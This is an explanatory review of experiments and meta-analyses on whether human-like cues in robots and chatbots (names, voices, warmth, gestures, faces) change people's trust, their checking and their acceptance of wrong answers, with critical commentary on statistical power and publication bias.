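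Participants used one of three cars in a driving simulator, including an ordinary one that they drove themselves. The human-like car had a name, a voice and a gender (Waytz, Slate, 2014). People in that car reported trusting it more, had a more relaxed heart rate during a simulated accident and blamed the car less afterwards, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Self-Driving Cars More Human May Gain Drivers’ Trust*.

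The questionnaire and heart monitor measured trust and blame. They would not record whether someone who trusted the self-driving car too much had stopped watching the road. The voice may also have been useful as well as human-like, since a voice can tell passengers what the car is about to do.

Cohn and colleagues (2024) studied whether people trust a language-model system more when it speaks its answers and refers to itself in the first person. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) reports that people in the study who found the system more human-like thought its information more accurate and saw less risk in the possible consequences of misinformation. A reliability rating for a system that answers questions should measure perceived accuracy. But a higher rating doesn't show that people accepted wrong answers or checked the system less often.

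### A friendlier chatbot in six countries

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues first had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday topics such as food. On a rating scale, 75% described the chatbot as at least somewhat conscious. Yet fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness when they explained in their own words what had made it seem human or not. They wrote about how the conversation flowed (32%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24%) and how fast it replied (23%). These qualities partly reflect how well the chatbot performs, since understanding what people mean makes it more useful as well as more humanlike.

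The researchers then gave 2,400 people in six countries one of four versions of a text chat, none with a voice or body. The researchers separately varied two sets of cues. The first was a human name and emoji, casual language and replies that arrived at uneven speeds. The second was warmth, empathy and friendly follow-up questions.

The version with both sets of cues scored about 0.4 points higher for human-likeness on a five-point scale than the version with neither. People also sent it more messages (d = 0.25). But they did not judge it significantly more competent or intelligent, and they did not trust it more. In a game with rewards, they chose how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot, and the amounts for the two versions differed by d = 0.002. This is better evidence of no effect than most null results with robots, because the researchers showed that the difference was within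 a limit they had set, d = 0.20.

However, the game resembles the one people played with Nexi, and entrusting points to a chatbot differs from believing what it says. Chats about favourite foods also contain few statements that could be false. The researchers therefore measured trust, but not whether people checked the chatbot's answers or accepted wrong ones. They concluded that human-like design had not produced over-trust in everyday conversations, but over-trust depends on the chatbot's performance, which they did not vary or measure.

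Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust stayed the same because people thought no better of the chatbot's abilities. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (2026), by Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, supports this only in part. Across more than 2,000 conversations with language models, competence predicted trust but not how human-like a model seemed, while warmth predicted both.

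The paper's abstract emphasises differences between countries. Brazilians reported more trust in the human-like chatbot, while Japanese participants reported less trust in the version with a name and casual language but no added warmth. The researchers acknowledge that these results are exploratory. With about 100 people per version in each country, they could reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.4 or more. They also compared three human-like versions with the plainest one on six outcomes in six countries, and about five of those 108 comparisons would be "significant" by chance alone.

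### Warmth and wrong answers

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded whether people checked a chatbot's answers and whether they accepted wrong ones. Their 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer, which was right for three questions and wrong for three. One question was which non-primates first recognised themselves in a mirror. The correct answer was bottlenose dolphins, but some participants saw a chatbot choose Asian elephants.

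About half the participants used a warm chatbot, which began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. The others used a neutral chatbot that gave the same information plainly. Everyone could search the web, ask the chatbot more questions or use other AI systems, and a browser extension logged the pages they visited.

Warmth made no significant difference to checking. People seemed to follow their own habits, as 82 of them visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 did so for none. These large differences make the estimate imprecise, so warmth could still have had a moderate effect in either direction.

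When the chatbot was wrong, its warmth roughly doubled the odds that a participant would choose the same answer (odds ratio 95% interval about 1.1 to 3.9, p = 0.03). Someone with an even chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a 67% chance of accepting it from the warm one.

Warmth seems to have made people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong. Yazan and colleagues emphasise that warmth increased agreement specifically when the chatbot was wrong, but their figures don't support that distinction. When the chatbot was right, warmth multiplied the odds of agreement by about 1.9, almost the same as when it was wrong, and the result just missed significance (p = 0.057).

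Warmth also did not significantly reduce people's accuracy when the chatbot was wrong. This is possible because each question had four options, so a person who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick another wrong one. The researchers also excluded anyone who had agreed with the chatbot every time and finished within five minutes. This removed careless participants but may also have removed some of the people who relied on the chatbot most.

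Agreement depended much more on how difficult people thought a question was for the chatbot. The harder they thought it was, the less often they accepted the answer, and agreement was more strongly linked to perceived difficulty than to general trust in chatbots. This fits the suggestion from the evacuation and home-robot experiments that people follow a machine when they think it is good at the task. But participants rated the difficulty after answering, so some may have justified rejecting the chatbot's answer by rating the question as difficult.

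### A financial adviser called David

Reani and colleagues had 1,256 people ask a simulated adviser how to invest their savings. Each person saw one of eight versions of the adviser, which differed in picture (a computer or a man's photograph), name (a bot number or "David") and way of communicating (procedural, or friendly with small talk).

The friendly style made the adviser seem slightly more human, by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. The photograph had a smaller, borderline effect, and the name had practically none. None of the three significantly changed cognitive or affective trust.

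People who found the adviser more human-like trusted it more, with a correlation of 0.39 for cognitive trust and 0.59 for affective trust. The researchers argue that the design increases trust by making the adviser seem more human-like. But participants rated human-likeness and trust in the same sitting, so a good overall impression of the adviser could have raised both ratings.

Even if the link is causal, it would make the design's effect on trust very small. The fully human-like adviser scored 0.57 points higher for human-likeness than the fully machine-like one. Using the published correlation and standard deviations, the expected rise in cognitive trust is:

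0.39 × (0.88 ÷ 1.64) × 0.57 ≈ 0.12 points

This difference is a d of about 0.14. With around 157 people per version, the comparison between these two advisers could reliably detect only a d of about 0.3 or larger, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't refute the researchers' explanation. But it suggests that a photograph, a name and some small talk do little to make financial advice seem more reliable.

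The abstract also claims more about risk than the results support, stating that anthropomorphism reduces perceived risk by raising both kinds of trust. People with more cognitive trust did see less risk in the investment, but people with more affective trust saw slightly more once the analysis accounted for the other ratings. Overall, people who found the adviser more human-like thought the investment was slightly riskier (a correlation of 0.10). The researchers did not record whether people checked the advice or would have accepted bad advice.

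### How far the robot results carry over to chatbots

Among the experiments on systems without a robot body, different teams measured different parts of the problem.

| Experiment | Trust | Checking | Acceptance of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waytz and colleagues | Higher with name, voice and gender | Not measured | Not measured |
| Cohn and colleagues | Accuracy ratings higher among people who found the system human-like | Not measured | Not measured |
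| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | No overall change | Not measured | Not measured |
| Yazan and colleagues | Only trust in chatbots generally | No clear change | Higher with warmth |
| Reani and colleagues | No direct change | Not measured | Not measured |

A chatbot's warmth may therefore change what people accept without changing how much they say they trust it, much as a robot's presence may affect what people do more than how they rate the robot. But this comparison combines different chatbots, tasks and participants. To test the idea, researchers would have to measure both reliability ratings and agreement with wrong answers in the same experiment.

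Results from robots also don't apply directly to chatbots, because "reliable" means something different for each. Mel's reliability items are about whether a machine will work properly every time. A chatbot that is always available and replies within seconds could deserve full marks on these items while getting many facts wrong. And if people doubted Mel because its moving parts looked likely to break, that reason wouldn't apply to a chatbot, which has none.

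A chatbot's errors are also harder to see. People who followed the guide robot into the wrong room knew that it had got lost. A chatbot's false claim that Asian elephants were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror is an ordinary, fluent sentence, so readers have to know the answer already or look it up to find the mistake.

How often this happens depends heavily on the model. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured how often leading models guess instead of admitting they don't know, on questions they can't answer correctly. It reported a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at its maximum effort setting, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). If two models with these rates each answered 80 of 100 questions correctly, the first would give about one wrong answer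 and the second about twelve. A user who couldn't spot the wrong answers would have little reason to rate the second model as less reliable, and might prefer it because it answers more questions.

Some of the robot experiments suggest that people use appearance to fill gaps in what they know. If so, manner could matter more for a chatbot whose accuracy they can't see. Fluent language alone may give the impression of a capable mind. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call this "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. They argue that people may respond to a system as if it had a mind even when they know it is a computer.

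The small effects of names, photographs and emojis are at most weak evidence against this, because even the plainest chatbot in these experiments was fluent. Participants rated Yazan and colleagues' neutral chatbot at 4.78 out of 7 for warmth, above the midpoint. Mel's still version, by contrast, lacked nearly all of the movements being tested. The chatbot experiments tested the effect of adding more human-like touches to a system that already talks like a person, so they can't show how much people trust it because it talks that way.

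People can also rely on a chatbot without thinking it reliable. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed and observed 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore who used chatbots every day. One business owner kept using a chatbot after it failed to produce a promised presentation ten hours before she was due to meet investors. A medical student who asked for investment advice received a made-up figure and didn't notice until much later. The error did not make him more cautious, and he told the researchers that the chatbot "isn't supposed to be reliable."

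Beacock and colleagues conclude that such users care more about what a chatbot helps them do than about its errors. However, they recruited only daily users, so the sample excluded people who had given up on chatbots because of errors. The interviews still show why a low reliability rating would be poor evidence that someone won't rely on a chatbot too much. The medical student would presumably have given the chatbot a low rating, but he missed its mistake.

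### Remedies for accepting wrong answers

Making answers easy to check is one remedy, but not a complete one. Everyone in Yazan and colleagues' experiment could open a web search with one click, and people still accepted wrong answers. The experiment had no comparison group without search, so it can't show whether search helped. Visiting more ordinary websites was not associated with higher accuracy, perhaps because the researchers had chosen questions on which websites disagree.

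People who consulted other AI systems answered more accurately. But the same people were no more accurate on questions where they consulted those systems more than usual, so something else about them, such as general skill at finding information, may explain their better results. People with more of what the researchers call chatbot literacy (familiarity with AI terms) were better at finding the right answer when the chatbot was wrong (p = 0.012). This may also have another explanation, because nobody tested whether teaching chatbot literacy would help.

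Another remedy is to have the system state its uncertainty. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) tested this with medical questions. When the AI began its answers with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and answered more accurately. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Participants could also look for other sources. Yazan and colleagues report that web search reduced blind agreement and improved accuracy, but people with access to the AI still did worse overall than people without it.

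First-person wording is a human-like cue, so this result shows that such cues can reduce reliance as well as increase it. But "I'm not sure", like a robot's trembling, helps users only if it tends to come before wrong answers. Users get no such warning when a model guesses without expressing doubt.

Designers could also make chatbots less warm. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people agreed with fewer wrong answers when the chatbot was neutral, but they also seemed to agree with fewer right ones, and their overall accuracy did not differ significantly. That chatbot was right only half the time. If a chatbot were right nine times out of ten, a cooler tone that made people equally wary of every answer could lead them to reject more correct answers than wrong ones.

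## What the pooled studies show

Most of the experiments described so far are too small to show how much a robot's manner matters compared with its performance. A meta-analysis can help by converting the results of many studies to one scale, usually d or the correlation r, and averaging them, with more weight given to larger studies. If a study of 20 people finds a d of 0.8 and a study of 200 finds 0.2, the simple average is 0.5, but weighting by the number of people gives about 0.25.

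A pooled average depends on what goes into it, and the main meta-analyses of trust in robots combined very different things under names such as "attributes" and "movement".

### Performance and appearance

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) pooled 10 studies that reported correlations with trust and 11 that compared groups in experiments. The overall averages, r = 0.26 and d = 0.71, are hard to interpret because they mix the effects of the robot, its user and the surroundings. The separate figures for the robot are more useful. They are divided into "performance", which covers matters such as reliability and false alarms, and "attributes", which includes anthropomorphism but also the robot's personality and how close it was to the user.

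| Factor | Correlational studies: r (95% interval) | The same r as a d | Experiments: d (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.34 (0.25 to 0.43), 5 studies | 0.72 | 0.71, 2 studies |
| Attributes | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15), 5 studies | 0.06 | 0.47 (0.28 to 0.65), 8 studies |

Performance has the larger effect in both columns, but only the correlational studies show a clear gap. In the experiments, the confidence interval for attributes nearly reaches the estimate for performance, which is based on only two studies. The included papers also contain both Kidd's thesis and a later paper by Kidd and Breazeal that reanalysed data from the same 82 people, so some participants may be counted twice.

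The effects of attributes also varied a lot. Hancock and colleagues estimated their variance, after accounting for chance, at 0.19, a standard deviation of about 0.44. If the true effects follow a bell curve around 0.47, 95% of them lie between roughly −0.4 and 1.3. In that case, some changes to a robot's attributes would lower trust, as Mel's gestures lowered its reliability rating.

A more basic problem with asking which factor matters more is that the effect of performance depends on how far apart the experimenter sets the good robot and the bad one. Suppose that every ten points of accuracy raise trust by 0.2 standard deviations. An experimenter who compares robots that are right 70% and 90% of the time will find a d of 0.4, and one who compares 50% with 90% will find 0.8. Appearance has no such scale, so nobody can say whether adding a face is a bigger or smaller change than adding 20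 points of accuracy. The figures from Hancock and colleagues therefore apply only to the differences that researchers chose to test.

Nearly all the trust scores were also questionnaire ratings taken once, after the interaction, so the averages say very little about reliance.

In 2021, Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch published a larger meta-analysis of human-like robot design, covering 78 studies and about 6,000 people. They found a medium positive effect for all outcomes combined, but no benefit for perceived safety, empathy or how well people did the task. Most of the studies measured how people perceived the robot, so the overall figure is poor evidence about reliability in particular.

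### Gesture, gaze, face and voice

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot* (Xu, Chen and You, 2023) divides the broad category of "attributes" into single cues, which is more useful to a designer choosing between moving arms and a better voice. It pools 44 results on trust from 4,147 people, covering virtual characters and voice assistants as well as robots. On average, the more natural or human-like version of a cue raised trust slightly (r between 0.14 and 0.17, or a d of about 0.3).

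Xu and colleagues give a range for the average because nine of the 44 results came from papers that reported only that a difference was not significant. They first counted these results as zero, which probably makes the average too low, and then left them out, which probably makes it too high.

Their category of facial cues combines gaze with facial expression. The table separates the two, using the individual results that they list.

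| Cue | Results | People | r | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 13 | 912 | 0.10 to 0.12 | 0.2 |
| Voice | 8 | 1,456 | 0.13 | 0.3 |
| Gaze | 3 | 273 | 0.08 to 0.24 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Face or facial expression | 3 | 200 | 0.30 | 0.6 |
| Movement | 8 | 567 | 0.20 to 0.31 | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| Language | 7 | 510 | 0.22 | 0.5 |

Movement looks like one of the strongest cues, but much of the effect comes from van den Brule and colleagues' comparison of smooth and trembling robots. Without it, the lower estimate for movement falls from 0.20 to 0.11. A trembling arm looks faulty, so people may have judged the trembling robot less reliable because it seemed broken, which would not show that gestures make a robot seem more reliable.

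Only one of the eight movement results is specifically about conversational gestures. In that experiment, 110 people met a robot called Alpha that either gestured or made random movements, and they trusted the gesturing version more (d of about 0.5). The experiment had no motionless version, so the pooled figure for movement doesn't show whether a gesturing robot seems more reliable than a still one.

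The figure for appearance is even less certain. Two of its 13 results are correlations between a virtual character's body size and ratings of its ethics. They are weighted heavily because they come from large samples, and leaving them out halves the lower estimate to about 0.05 (95% interval roughly −0.03 to 0.14). That is close to no effect, much like the result for Otto's two bodies.

Comparisons of a human voice with a synthetic one average about 0.11, and comparisons of speech with text average about 0.10. The strongest voice result came from comparing a smiling voice with a neutral one.

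Hoffmann and colleagues had 81 people work with Pepper, which either made errors or didn't, and either spoke warmly or didn't. Xu and colleagues classed both comparisons as language results, although the first is about errors. By their figures, freedom from errors raised trust by a d of about 0.7 and warm wording by about 0.3. This is a fairer comparison of performance and manner than the one across studies, because both numbers come from the same people and the same trust scale, but it still depends on how bad the errors were.

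Xu and colleagues define trust as perceived competence or reliability, but they also included scores for credibility and ethics. When a study measured cognitive and affective trust separately, they averaged the two. Their averages could therefore rise without any rise in perceived reliability.

Researchers who pooled the studies also found that cues affected trust more when the robot was physically present. They took this to mean that people may find a present robot more reliable. But the result measures how much cues change trust, and that effect could be larger in person even if average trust were the same in person and on a screen.

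### When people are unsure how good the robot is

*A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) continues from where Hancock and colleagues stopped, covering papers from 2011 to mid-2020. It sorts 21 studies by what made the participants vulnerable. The table gives the average effects, excluding four extreme results. Hedges' g is d corrected for small samples.

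| Source of vulnerability | Studies | Average g | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depending on a robot of uncertain competence | 7 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Giving a robot personal information | 4 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Risking money in an economic game | 5 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Being near a large, heavy robot | 3 | 0.13 | 0.29 |

McKenna and colleagues concluded that researchers who want to build trust should improve performance in the first situation, where the user doesn't know how reliable the robot will be. That advice is sensible, but these numbers don't support it, because the four averages don't differ significantly from each other (p = 0.53), even though only the first differs significantly from zero.

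Most of the studies in the first row varied the robot's voice, its gaze, what it said, or whether participants dealt with a robot or a tablet, rather than how well the robot performed. The study that came closest to varying ability compared a robot whose software learned with one whose software didn't. It found a very large effect (g = 3.03), and McKenna and colleagues removed the study as an outlier.

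So the 0.49 mostly reflects the robot's manner. This fits the suggestion that people rely on a robot's manner when they know little about its ability, because these were the situations in which they knew least. To test that properly, an experimenter would have to tell only some participants the robot's success rate and see whether the same gestures had a smaller effect on them than on the others.

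### Why small experiments disagree

For two equal groups and the usual threshold of p below 0.05, the number of people needed in each group for 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real effect) is roughly:

n ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

For a d of 0.5, this approximation gives 63 people per group, and an exact calculation gives 64. For a d of 0.2, the approximation gives about 390. With 20 people per group, an experiment reaches 80% power only if d is at least about 0.9. Mel's gestures had an effect that large, but none of the averages for single cues comes close.

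Robot experiments are usually much smaller than this formula requires. Of the 36 comparisons McKenna and colleagues list, half had 45 people or fewer in total, and only one had the 128 needed to detect a d of 0.5. If the true effect were 0.33, the average they found after removing the outliers, an experiment that split 45 people into two groups would detect it about one time in five.

Suppose that gestures raise reliability ratings by a d of 0.5, and that many laboratories each test this with 20 people per group. About a third of them will get a significant result, and roughly one in 18 will find that gestures lowered the ratings. There is about a two in three chance that any three of the laboratories will disagree about whether the effect is significant, even though they ran the same experiment on the same kind of people. Readers might then attribute the disagreement to the robots or the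 tasks when it is due to chance.

In one driving simulation that McKenna and colleagues include, a sociable NAO robot raised trust by 1.34 compared with a voice alone, while a less sociable NAO raised it by 0.30. Each comparison had 11 people. The 95% intervals, calculated from those figures, run from about 0 to 2.7 for the sociable robot and from −0.9 to 1.5 for the less sociable one, so the two results are compatible.

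Low power does more harm when journals and researchers prefer to publish significant results, a tendency known as publication bias. With 20 people per group, a result is significant only if the observed d is at least 0.64. Every significant result in the invented example therefore overstates the true effect of 0.5, and their average is about 0.85. A meta-analyst who could find only those results would overestimate the effect by about 70%, and adding more studies of the same kind would make the wrong answer look more certain.

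Xu and colleagues checked for publication bias by calculating how many unpublished studies with no effect it would take to make the average non-significant. This fail-safe number was 4,066, far above their threshold of 355. The threshold is normally five times the number of results plus ten, and 355 corresponds to 69 results, the total for trust and their other outcome, social presence. The check seems to have combined both outcomes, so it doesn't show whether the trust results would pass on their own. It also shows only that the average is unlikely to be zero, not whether it is too large.

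Incomplete reporting can have a similar effect. McKenna and colleagues found 85 suitable papers but could use only 21, because the others lacked the necessary averages, spreads or group sizes. Researchers may be less careful to report these numbers when they find no significant difference. Xu and colleagues had to code nine results, a fifth of their total, as zero because the studies reported them only as "not significant", which suggests that this is common.

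### Human-likeness as built and as perceived

Experimenters can vary how human-like a robot is, for example by giving one version a face, or they can ask users how human-like it seems. Only the first method can directly test whether a cue changes trust.

Natarajan and Gombolay (2020) had people answer a timed maths quiz with hints from robots. According to *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025), the robots were Pepper, NAO, Kuri and Sawyer, and participants met them either physically or in virtual form. One version of the robots was always correct, and the others were apologetic, blamed the user or seemed indifferent. Participants rated their trust in the robot and how human-like it was.

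Natarajan and Gombolay reported that the robot's behaviour and its perceived anthropomorphism were the most important predictors of trust. Alipour and colleagues cite this as evidence that features such as gestures and voice raise trust. But in a single experiment with 75 people, Xu and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between the human-like NAO and the mechanical Sawyer, or between the physical and virtual robots.

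Both findings can be true. If 100 people meet the same robot, and those who are fond of gadgets rate it as both more human-like and more trustworthy than the others do, the two ratings will correlate, perhaps strongly, even though the robot's cues were the same for everyone. Trust could also come first, if people who received good hints from the robot then concluded that it had something like a mind. A company that gave its robots faces because of the correlation might therefore gain nothing. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' study, a name and a warm manner made a chatbot seem more human but did not increase trust in it.

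Even when a study deliberately varies human-likeness, ratings need to be separated from reliance. Alipour and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Kulms and Kopp in which an adviser appeared as a computer, a virtual character or a person. How far people trusted the advice during the task depended on its quality, not on the adviser's appearance. Yet people tended to say that they trusted the more human-like adviser more. A meta-analyst who pooled only the questionnaires would have counted this as evidence that human-like design increases trust.

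### Almost human

Even if human-likeness raises trust, it might not do so for robots that seem almost human. In 1970, the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people warm to robots as the robots become more human-like, but suddenly find them eerie when they are almost human. He expected this dip, known as the uncanny valley, to end once a robot was indistinguishable from a person.

Alipour and colleagues reviewed 53 studies of the uncanny valley and trust, 41 of which tested the link between them. Seventeen studies reported a direct effect, 24 reported an effect that depended on other factors or worked through them, and ten reported no effect. Some studies appear in more than one group. The review counted what each paper claimed without weighting by study size or quality, so the counts can't be turned into an average effect.

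The clearest evidence for a dip in trust comes from Mathur and Reichling, who showed people pictures of robot faces and had them decide how much of $100 in play money to entrust to each robot. People entrusted less to robots whose faces they liked less, including the almost-human ones. Like Nexi's token game, this task measures trust in a robot's intentions, not its dependability.

The dip in trust for almost-human robots also varies with the robot's job and the user's age. Among 505 people who saw pictures of humanoid robots, an almost-human appearance harmed trust less when the robot was a tutor than when it was a hotel receptionist. In another study, younger and middle-aged adults trusted almost-human faces less, while people over 60 trusted robots more the more human the robots looked.

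In 42 of the 53 studies, participants judged agents only indirectly, for example from pictures, videos or transcripts. None of the 53 measured trust itself through behaviour during a live interaction. The uncanny valley also may not matter much for most robots in the gesture experiments, because they don't look human enough. One, for example, is a penguin with a moving beak. The effect is more likely to matter for Furhat, which has a projected face.

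### People and machines that perform equally well

Comparing human partners with artificial ones gives a rough idea of how much human-likeness could add to trust, because a person is as human-like as a partner can be. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, pooled 146 studies in which participants dealt with either a human partner or an artificial one that performed the same role equally well. The artificial partners included robots, virtual characters and chatbots. Negative values mean lower scores for the artificial partner.

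| Outcome | Studies | Average g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust shown in behaviour | 18 | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |
| Trust ratings | 25 | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 |
| Perceived competence | 23 | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 |
| Likeability | 28 | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 |
| Generous or helpful behaviour towards the partner | 9 | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 |

People were less generous to machines than to human partners and liked machines less, but they relied on both about equally. Zhou and colleagues calculated that the data on trusting behaviour were about 13 times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. The ratio was only about three for trust ratings, so people may still rate human partners as slightly more trustworthy. Zhou and colleagues found little sign of publication bias.

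Even the lower limit for trust ratings is a difference of only 0.23. If being human adds so little on average when performance is equal, a few gestures are unlikely to regularly add much more. But people may expect machines to be more accurate than humans, as they did at the start of Maehigashi and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, and that expectation could cancel out a real benefit of seeming human. A gesturing robot might then benefit both from being a machine and from seeming human. The trust ratings also varied widely between studies (I² of 77%), so the small average may hide larger differences in both directions.

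The result for competence is harder to explain, since the partners performed equally well. People underrated physical machines more (g = −0.67) than virtual ones (−0.23). But Zhou and colleagues did not assign bodies at random, so the studies with physical machines may have differed from the others in many other ways. The gap in perceived competence was also smaller when the machine and the human partner looked alike than when they didn't, at −0.17, and was no longer significant. In some of the studies where they looked alike, both partners may have been text on a screen, with only the label "human" or "computer" to tell them apart.

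Zhou and colleagues pooled no experiments that used generative AI, because the generative AI experiments they found did not meet their criteria. Their comparison therefore describes how people treated machines that mostly followed rules or scripts, or that a hidden person controlled. People who have used fluent chatbots every day may start with quite different expectations of a machine's competence.
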